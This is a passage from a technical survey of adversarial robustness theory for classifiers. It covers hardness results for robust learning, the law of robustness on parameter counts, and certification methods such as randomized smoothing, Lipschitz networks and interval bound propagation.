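The second term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Suppose p rises from below one half to above it within a stretch of length h along some line. A classifier must either give the whole stretch one label, which adds ordinary error of order h², or change its label there, which makes the inputs within ε of the change vulnerable and adds error of order ε. If p may vary more abruptly, there can be more such crossings, and the second term can become larger than ε. For instance, it is of order ε^(2/3) if α = 1 and p changes at most in proportion to the square root of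 distance.

This second term is a form of the lowest robust error that the distribution allows. It arises because inputs fill the cube without gaps and p is continuous, so the classes meet wherever the label changes. If a gap wider than 2ε separates the classes, as may be true of photographs when ε is small, the nearest-class rule avoids this error.

### A hidden subspace

A learner that checks 2^d candidates one by one to find the best needs exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task and proved that no statistical query algorithm can solve it much faster. Such an algorithm submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries. Logistic regression, gradient descent and most other common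 learning algorithms fit this model, and so does adversarial training when each step uses an average over many perturbed examples.

The task relies on distributions that have the same first few moments but different shapes. For example, one distribution on a line puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1, and another puts two thirds at 0 and one sixth at each of −√3 and √3. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, yet every point of one is at least 0.73 from every point of the other. Distributions with more points can match more moments of the Gaussian, but their points lie closer together.

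Bubeck and colleagues slightly blurred two such combs and hid them along a few random directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, one class follows the first comb and the other class follows the second, while along all other directions both classes are standard Gaussian. A classifier given the hidden directions can check which comb an input fits, and once d is large enough it tolerates ℓ2 perturbations of any chosen constant size (a typical input has length √d). On the order of d examples contain enough information to find the directions. But a query reveals almost nothing unless its function depends on nearly the right directions, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions to try. The number of queries needed is therefore exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

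At this stage even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues then added one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is always right and easy to learn. But an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase the difference, leaving only the hidden combs to distinguish the classes.

The statistical query model excludes some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues expect that method to fail here too, because distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution. Some problems are exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms but easy for another algorithm. In all known cases, that other algorithm solves linear equations over a finite field, whereas this task has real-valued inputs.

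### Tasks built from cryptography

To prove a limit that covers every efficient algorithm, researchers have to assume that some problem is hard. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the statistical query model with a standard cryptographic assumption. Its robust classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. But *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) observes that the efficient version of this classifier can correct only a constant number of changed bits, however long the input is.

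Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits change. Their main construction also uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and a string s and returns a bit F(s) that no efficient algorithm can predict without the key. An input from class 0 consists of the bit 0 followed by an encoding of s and F(s). An input from class 1 consists of the bit 1 followed by an encoding of s and the opposite of F(s).

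Anybody can classify these inputs by reading the first bit. Once an adversary overwrites that bit, a classifier must determine whether the encoded bit is F(s) or its opposite. This is easy with the key, even if the adversary also changes up to an eighth of all the bits, but an efficient learner without the key can do no better than guess. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography depends on that assumption.

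In one variation of this construction, no efficient algorithm can predict the function F, with or without a key, so a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does. This variation needs no cryptographic assumption, but producing the examples may take too much computation. A second variation uses the codewords of a random linear code as one class and the same codewords with every bit flipped as the other. A learner can easily classify these inputs and even generate new ones, but it cannot learn to classify them robustly if the standard problem of learning parity with noise is hard. An efficient robust classifier does exist in this variation, and it tolerates on the order of √d changed bits.

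Computational hardness can also hinder the adversary. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a learning problem and a classifier for which adversarial examples are much harder to find when the attacker has limited computing power. It also proves a converse, that such an advantage over limited attackers implies that NP contains hard problems.

### Efficient algorithms with guarantees

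Efficient robust learning is possible for some distributions. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) try to match the best linear classifier, even when no linear classifier fits the data perfectly. They assume that the inputs have mean zero, equal variance in all directions, light tails and a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave). The standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube meet these conditions. Only a fraction of order ε of such inputs lies within ℓ2 distance ε of a linear boundary, so linear classifiers are robust for small ε.

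However, the fastest known method for learning them fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs the polynomial's sign, rather than a linear classifier. Such a classifier can be fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 Gaussian coordinates changes whenever one of them crosses zero, and for more than half of all inputs, at least one coordinate is within 0.01 of zero.

Lange and Vasilyan repair the method in three steps. They first fit the polynomial under constraints that limit how much random noise can change its value. They then turn its values into labels, using a different cut-off in each of four slabs of the input space, to keep the classifier both accurate and stable. Finally, they flip the label of any point that disagrees with most of its random neighbours. Let a be the allowed excess over the best linear classifier's error. The resulting classifier's ordinary error exceeds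 that of the best linear classifier by at most order a, and at most a fraction of order ε + a of inputs have a differently labelled point within distance ε. The running time and the number of examples are both about d^(1/a²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that aim only for ordinary accuracy, so robustness adds little to the time and data needed.

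Lange and colleagues extended this to much broader classes of function, but only for Gaussian inputs. They consider all functions for which at most a share Br of inputs lies within distance r of the boundary, for every r. Their learner's accuracy is within a of the best such function's, and perturbations within the budget ε can change its prediction on at most a share of order Bε of inputs. When Bε is at most of order a, the learner takes time d^(B²/a²), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

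| Functions | B, up to a constant | Running time for small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, balls | 1 | d^(1/a²) |
| Intersections of m half-spaces | √(log m) | d^(log m/a²) |
| Any combination of m half-spaces | m | d^(m²/a²) |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | d^(√d/a²) |

The label-flipping step is not enough for these classes, because it would erase a correct band of labels much narrower than ε. Lange and colleagues would like to limit how much the polynomial varies within distance ε of a typical input, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard. So they give the polynomial one extra variable, s, and require it to rise with s at least as fast as it changes in any direction of the input. If it does, its values at s = −ε and s = ε bracket everything it can reach within ε of the input at s = 0. The algorithm keeps this bracket narrow on average. (The actual requirement is slightly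 looser, and the proof handles the exceptions.)

All of this is consistent with the hidden-comb task, whose inputs are not Gaussian. A robust classifier is possible in that task because of the gaps between the combs, and many truly Gaussian inputs would fall in those gaps.

"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in d when a and B are fixed. For d = 3,072, B = 1 and a = 0.1, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps, even without the logarithmic factors. These algorithms prove that accuracy and robustness can in theory be combined with almost no extra penalty, but nobody could run them on images at that accuracy.

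### Do photographs hide their classes this well?

The constructed tasks prove that finding a robust classifier can be computationally infeasible even when one exists and a modest number of examples determine it. Like image classification, these tasks have an easy signal that an ordinary learner picks up and a small perturbation destroys. But what remains after the perturbation in these tasks is a secret, such as a key or a random subspace, whereas a perturbed photograph of a dog still visibly shows a dog.

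Degwekar and colleagues give a more formal reason for doubt. Suppose that an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient algorithm can learn one. Then the two classes, after the adversary has perturbed them, differ greatly, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart without inside knowledge. Cryptographers know how to build one-way functions from any such pair. Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised if photographs of everyday objects could be used this way, so they suggest that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

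Their argument covers only a strong form of hardness, in which one efficient adversary reduces every efficient learner to guessing. CIFAR-10 is not that hard at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since the best network that Zhang and Evans cited in 2021 had 66% robust accuracy, and guessing gives 10%. Reaching human accuracy may still be infeasible, and no theorem rules this out. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

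## How many parameters does a robust network need?

A model needs only about N adjustable parameters to reproduce N labels, because each label is one equation to satisfy. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that reproducing noisy labels with a smooth function takes about d times as many, where d is the input dimension. They call this the law of robustness, and they measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the function's maximum steepness.

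### What the law states

The labels in this setting are numbers between −1 and 1, and they are noisy, so the same input could have received a different label. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. Even the best predictor, which outputs the average label at each input, has a mean squared error of σ² on new data. A model whose training error is well below σ² has therefore memorized some of the noise. The law states that if a model with P parameters reaches a training error of σ² − τ, then with high probability

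$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}},$$

where ≳ hides a constant and some logarithms. Since σ is at most 1, the right-hand side is at least τ√(Nd/P).

The law assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1, so two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. With P = N and d = 784, √(Nd/P) is 28, and a function that steep can go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.07. The model needs Nd parameters to bring the square root down to 1.

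A simple construction shows that about Nd parameters are also enough. The function is a sum of bumps, one centered at each training input, with a height equal to the input's label and a value that fades to zero at distance 1. Random inputs on a sphere are more than 1 apart, so the sum matches every label and its slope stays moderate. Storing the function takes d + 1 numbers per example. A smaller model can first project the inputs onto P/N dimensions, which shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √(Nd/P). The bumps then have to be steeper by the same factor, which matches the law's lower bound on the slope.

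### Why smooth functions rarely match random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model must match all of them:

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that smooth functions stay close to their average, f(x) differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). The constant c depends on the distribution and is 1 for a Gaussian.
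2. If the average of f is zero or less, then f(x) = 1 requires a deviation of at least 1, so its probability is at most 2exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the average is positive, the same limit applies to f(x) = −1. For d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, this is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷.
3. About half of the N labels have the value that f rarely takes. The inputs are independent, so f matches all the labels with probability of at most about exp(−Nd/(4cL²)).
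4. Among M such functions, the probability that at least one matches is at most M times as large.
5. Rounding each of the P parameters to a fine grid hardly changes the model's output. The number of grid settings is exponential in P, so ln M is about P times a logarithmic factor.
6. A match is therefore unlikely unless P, times that factor, is at least about Nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke handle partial fits by averaging the product of f(x) and the label noise over the training data. If the training error is σ² − τ, this average must be at least τ/4. A smooth function typically varies by only about L/√d, so for a function chosen in advance the average is usually around σL/√(Nd). Only a very large family is likely to contain a function whose average reaches τ/4.

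Compressing a network does not avoid the law, because the proof counts functions. If a large network has only s nonzero weights, s replaces P in the law, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, also cannot avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

### From 47 million parameters to one million

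MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so Nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. Nd is therefore far higher than the number of parameters these networks needed.

They therefore replaced d with an effective dimension, since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The table gives their figures, which they describe as highly speculative.

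| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (N) | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per image (d) | 784 | about 200,000 |
| Nd | 47 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Assumed effective dimension | 15 to 150 | about 700 to 7,000 |
| Adjusted parameter count | 1 to 10 million | 10 to 100 billion |
| Networks trained for robustness by 2021 | 0.2 to 3 million | 0.1 to 1 billion |

On this estimate, ImageNet networks in 2021 may have lacked robustness because they were too small by a factor of about 100. But the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, and Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement of about 40 for ImageNet, which gives a parameter count of only 560 million. The estimate also assumes training on the full collection of 14 million photographs. Researchers usually train on a subset of about 1.28 million, which cuts every ImageNet parameter count by a factor of 11.

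The match on MNIST is also weak evidence, because many results would be consistent with a tenfold range of effective dimensions. In addition, the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law is about training error and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

The count also depends on the amount of noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of ±1 labels were flipped at random, σ² would be about 0.13. For a network that memorized every label, τ would then equal σ², and the raw MNIST count would fall from 47 million to about 6 million.

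All of these counts set the law's unknown constants to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, a preprint by Peter (2026), derives explicit but unoptimized constants. For Gaussian inputs with MNIST's N and d, and τ at its maximum of 1, its version of the law guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than 47 parameters. So the proven law describes how the required size grows with N and d, but it doesn't give a usable parameter count for any particular dataset.

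### Models with very large weights

Step 5 of the proof works only if the parameters are bounded, because an unbounded parameter has infinitely many grid settings. A single real number can encode a whole catalogue of functions. Bubeck and Sellke turned this into a three-layer network that breaks the law:

- They divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. As long as N is at most 2ᵈ/100, most training inputs have a cell to themselves.
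- Each way of labelling the cells +1 or −1 gives a function. Leaving a narrow gap between cells makes it possible to smooth that function to a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2).
- One adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2ᵈ), selects the function. With high probability, some setting matches at least three quarters of the random labels.

With P = 1 and N close to 2ᵈ/100, the law would require an exponentially large Lipschitz constant. However, the network uses an activation function (the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron) built for this purpose, and nobody can write it down explicitly.

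Two-layer networks behave differently. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(N/m) to fit random labels, however large its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this bound matches √(Nd/P) and implies that a smooth fit needs about one neuron per example. Shmalo's July 2026 preprint, *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

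Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the network's output along a hyperplane. After merging neurons whose creases coincide, a typical point on one crease lies on no other, so nothing can cancel the change of slope there. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L, so one can rewrite any such two-layer network with bounded weights, even if its original weights were enormous. The counting argument then works as before.

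Shmalo also constructs a ReLU network with 2N neurons that fits any N labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5, provided that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere usually are. In the preprint, Shmalo calls depth two the critical depth, but the proof covers piecewise-linear activations and the three-layer counterexample uses a different kind. Bubeck and Sellke left open whether a similar three-layer construction exists for ReLU networks.

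### Data without isoperimetry

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in their full dimension. Among CIFAR-10 images, for example, researchers have found sets that barely grow under small ℓ2 perturbations. The law also holds for a mixture of distributions, such as one for each class, if every component satisfies isoperimetry and there are few components compared with N.

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption. For any distribution in a ball of radius 1, they proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order τ√(N/P), which lacks the factor √d. They suggest that about N parameters may therefore be enough, and they point out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound does not show that a smaller model suffices, and for isoperimetric data the original law still requires about Nd parameters. Far fewer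 can suffice if the data vary in few directions. When the number of directions is a modest multiple of ln N, the bump construction needs only on the order of N ln N parameters.

Wu and colleagues also present their bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights. However, their bound is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √d, because it has the number of parameters under the square root instead of the number of neurons, and there are about d times as many parameters as neurons.

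A second bound, of order τN^(1/d), holds for models of any size. Even with unlimited parameters, a function that memorizes noise must become steep once the training inputs are crowded together. For N = 60,000, N^(1/d) is 1.01 when d = 784 and 3.0 when d = 10, so crowding is negligible in high dimensions unless N is exponentially large in d.

Peter's preprint keeps the original rate under weaker assumptions, but with some restrictive conditions:

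- Log-concave data, whose tails may be heavier than a Gaussian's, obey the law up to a factor that depends on ln d. With Peter's constants, the theorem covers only models with fewer than about 16 parameters per example. It therefore does not establish that a smooth fit needs Nd parameters when d is in the hundreds. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable.
- For mixtures, the bound depends on the average concentration of the components instead of the worst.
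- Successive examples may depend on one another through a Markov chain, in which each input depends only on the one before. The explicit conditions then restrict the theorem to models with fewer than one parameter per 10,000 examples.

For networks with K outputs, the preprint's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is weaker by at most a factor of √K.

### A steep function can still be robust

The law concerns the score's steepest slope anywhere (its Lipschitz constant), including places where no image ever falls. Suppose a classifier is robust on every real image, and we add a very narrow spike to its score at each mislabelled training image so that it reproduces the wrong label. The Lipschitz constant is now enormous, but an adversary can exploit a spike only from inputs within the perturbation budget of it. Yang and colleagues measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes that far exceed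 the usual ℓ∞ budget, so sufficiently narrow spikes would not affect any test image. Bubeck and Sellke themselves note that a function can match every label with an exponentially small average squared slope.

Another flaw of the Lipschitz constant is that dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 but changes none of the predicted labels. *The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. It considers a finite collection of classifiers, with the logarithm of the collection's size playing the role of P, and assumes that every classifier in it has some error on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than the smallest of those errors by τ, its average distance to a different label is at most of order (1/τ)√(P/(Nd)), for P of at least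 N and large d. Keeping that distance constant as d grows again takes about Nd parameters. The paper proves a similar law for infinite families, using the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

In many cases, concentration of measure already gives an equally strong limit. If a classifier splits the unit sphere evenly between two labels, the average distance to its decision boundary is at most about 0.8/√d, however many parameters it has. The new bound is never below the order of 1/√d, so it adds information mainly about classifiers that give the same label to almost all inputs, or to almost all inputs within each component of a mixture.

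Peng and Yang's January 2026 preprint, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, shows that memorizing noise can also harm robustness directly. They study all methods whose predictions are within a fixed tolerance of every noisy training label. Without an adversary, the best such method learns as fast as any other, because it can confine the noise to spikes at the training inputs. But an adversary can move a new input to whichever spike within the perturbation budget has the largest error. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the fit is exact, this adds an average squared error of σ² when one training input is within reach, and between seven and eight times as much when 100 are. More data can therefore make these methods less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The damage disappears if the tolerance is large enough that the methods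 don't have to fit most of the noise.

This damage depends on training inputs being close to new ones. If inputs were spread uniformly over the 3,072-dimensional cube, a given training input would lie within ℓ∞ distance 8/255 of a new input with probability below 10⁻³⁶⁹³. The result is therefore more relevant to low-dimensional data than to photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the law and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter*, a February 2026 preprint by More, Das and colleagues, gives a partial answer. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of σ² − τ, an adversary with budget ε can raise that error to at most (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)². The error on new noisy labels is at least σ², so robust training error is lower than robust test error whenever Lε is less than σ − √(σ² − τ). But even a perfect predictor of the average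 label has an error of σ² on noisy labels, so this gap does not show that the function predicts the average label badly. More and colleagues also recover the N^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues for the whole class of smooth functions, and give a bound for functions with small robust loss that also depends on ε.

A learner can avoid the law by not memorizing noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The law also doesn't guarantee that a large model will be robust, because a family with Nd parameters contains steep functions as well as smooth ones. Peter's preprint describes a result by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. The first, whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, was not robust at any size by their measure of sensitivity. The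 second, which approximates the training of a very wide network, became robust once it had about Nd parameters, provided that its activation function was symmetric about zero.

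## How much robustness can be certified in high dimensions?

A large network trained on plenty of data may well be robust, but its robustness still has to be certified separately for each input. Finding the largest radius within which a prediction cannot change is hard. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, credits Katz and others with the proof that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Practical methods therefore certify a radius smaller than the true one, so a small certified radius can mean either that the classifier is fragile or that the proof is weak.

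A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. This is a lower bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on the test set at that radius.

### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify predictions without analysing the network at all. They start from any base classifier and build a "smoothed" classifier from it:

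1. Make many copies of the input x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on the copies and answer with the most common label.
3. From the counts, estimate a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

To see where the radius comes from, suppose an adversary moves x by an ℓ2 distance r, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label covered at least a share p of the old cloud, and it must cover more than half of the new one to keep winning. Since p is all we know about the base classifier, we assume the worst case, in which the label's region covers a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one.

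The new cloud is denser than the old one on the side the adversary moved towards, and the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in that direction. The worst region therefore takes in all the points furthest back, up to a flat cut perpendicular to the move. It is a half-space, and the cut lies σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. After the move, the centre of the cloud is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the cut, so the label's share is

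$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16. On a 32×32 colour image, the noise has a typical length of 27.7, about 24 times that radius. No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the base classifier might be that half-space.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With these settings, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Smoothing still scales to large networks because it treats the base classifier as a black box.

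### Errors in noise

The half-space also gives a limit on robustness. Suppose the base classifier misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the inequality to study trained networks.

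The limit is again 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and the base classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. At least half of the noisy copies lie within 1.16 of an input that the base classifier gets wrong, yet the smoothed classifier keeps its answer everywhere within 1.16 of the clean image. Both can be true because the smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies, and the correct class can win that vote even if most copies are near an error.

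The inequality covers typical noisy copies of an image but not the clean image itself. If a linear classifier has error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the clean image is exactly σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the nearest error. With 1% error at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noise on a 32×32 colour image has a typical length of 5.54. Ford and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

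They also attacked the noisy images. For all five networks they tested, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows for the network's error rate in noise. A network can therefore become more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. This limit doesn't apply to photographs without added noise, so the agreement with the linear formula on those photographs is an observation about these networks.

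### What the ℓ2 radius guarantees in ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the ℓ∞ radius is about 5.3/255 when d = 3,072 and 0.8/255 when d = 150,528, the dimension of a 224×224 colour image. The second radius is less than one brightness step, and an 8-bit image file cannot record a change that small. Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with p = 0.99 would require σ to be about 0.75 for the smaller image and 5.2 for the larger one, with the full brightness range scaled to 1.

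The loss comes from using only p. Suppose an input has d = 150,528 values, the label depends on whether the first is above 0.5, and the base classifier reads that value. If the value is 0.9, the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.4. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives p = 0.79 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, which is exactly right, but this guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.4/√d, or about 0.26/255. A classifier that adds up all the values could have produced the same p, and its true ℓ∞ radius would be 0.26/255. A certificate based only on p must hold for both classifiers, so it can guarantee only the smaller radius.

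Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could avoid this loss:

- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that gives ℓ∞ robustness ε for every base classifier. For a fixed gap between the top two labels, the noise in at least 99% of the pixels must have a mean square of at least order dε².
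- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate for Gaussian noise. For noise spread uniformly over a cube, it falls at least as fast as 1/d.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) considers smoothing methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. None of them can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of order 1/√d or more, or at ℓ2 radii above a constant.

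All of these limits depend on how much noise the task can tolerate. Multiplying the noise by ten multiplies the certified radius by ten if p stays the same. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 7×7 block of a 224×224 image produces a 32×32 image and reduces noise of σ = 3.5 to σ = 0.5. The certified ℓ∞ radius is then the same as for a small image, but the classifier has to work from the noisy 32×32 version. Blum and colleagues expect the required noise to overwhelm the useful information eventually. Whether it does depends on how much of that information is in fine detail.

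For ℓ2 budgets, Gaussian smoothing has no comparable loss. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a bound by Wu and others that applies to any continuous noise symmetric about zero. The certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times a length that a fraction of about p of the noise vectors do not exceed. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ in every dimension, despite the factor of 1/√d.

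### Using more than one probability

The theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* doesn't apply to a method that measures more than p. For example, a half-space with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 would have p = 0.88 at σ = 1, so measuring any other value at σ = 1 rules out that half-space as the worst case. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists proposed remedies that include double sampling, which builds on this idea, and reducing the dimension of the data before smoothing. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that information about the smoothed classifier's slope or curvature also leads to larger radii. The extra information can be slow to compute. One method that computes many moments of the base classifier is 100 times slower than methods that use only p.

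Another weakness of smoothing is that it uses the same noise level σ for every input. Raising σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that choosing σ separately for each input is risky in high dimensions, because Gaussians with different σ become easier to tell apart as d grows. With d = 3,072, noise vectors have an average length of about 55σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ, so raising σ by only 5% almost always makes them longer. A worst-case base classifier could then change its prediction whenever σ changes.

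*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the ordinary certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified region. The method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and certify how far that choice holds, and a second to label the image with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, the method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. It takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

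Much of the recent progress has come from better base classifiers. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary pre-trained classifier labels it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned images still differ from the originals, and more so as σ grows. They trained the classifier on the noise that led to the most damaging differences, and reported the best certified ℓ2 results at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

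### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A deterministic certificate needs no sampling. Suppose the vector of a network's class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of length r then changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2·Lr. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin M, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

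One run of the network gives M, so the certificate costs almost nothing once L is known.

Finding a useful L for an ordinary network is difficult. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper bound, but the true value may be far lower. For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the bound is over 3,000. Most certifiable designs therefore keep each layer's constant at 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which don't change a vector's length.

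Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to illustrate that a margin indicates little about robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is also known. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Randomized smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz networks, but its smoothness comes from added noise rather than from the network's design. If q(x) is the probability that the base classifier assigns a particular label to x after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

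In principle, Lipschitz certificates can certify most of the robustness that is possible when there are two well-separated classes. The distance-based score of Yang and colleagues certifies a radius of ε on every input if the classes are more than 2ε apart. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with a constant of 1 on a bounded region, including a rescaled version of this score. They know of no such result for networks with several outputs. Even when a suitable network exists, training may not find it. Modern image models also often use attention layers, whose Lipschitz constant is infinite, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

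### Boxes, triangles and their limits

Other deterministic methods follow the set of perturbed inputs through the network. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, this set is a box with centre x and half-width ε in every coordinate. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a box that contains the outputs. A linear layer with weights W maps the centre as it would any input, and the half-widths are multiplied by |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. For a ReLU layer, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The aim is to find a lower bound on the correct class's score minus each other class's score (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). If all of these bounds are positive, the prediction is certified.

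The boxes grow too fast because they don't capture relations between coordinates. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and then back leaves it unchanged, but interval analysis encloses the result of each rotation in an upright box, and the final box is twice as wide as the original square. Networks can learn weights that keep the boxes small, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

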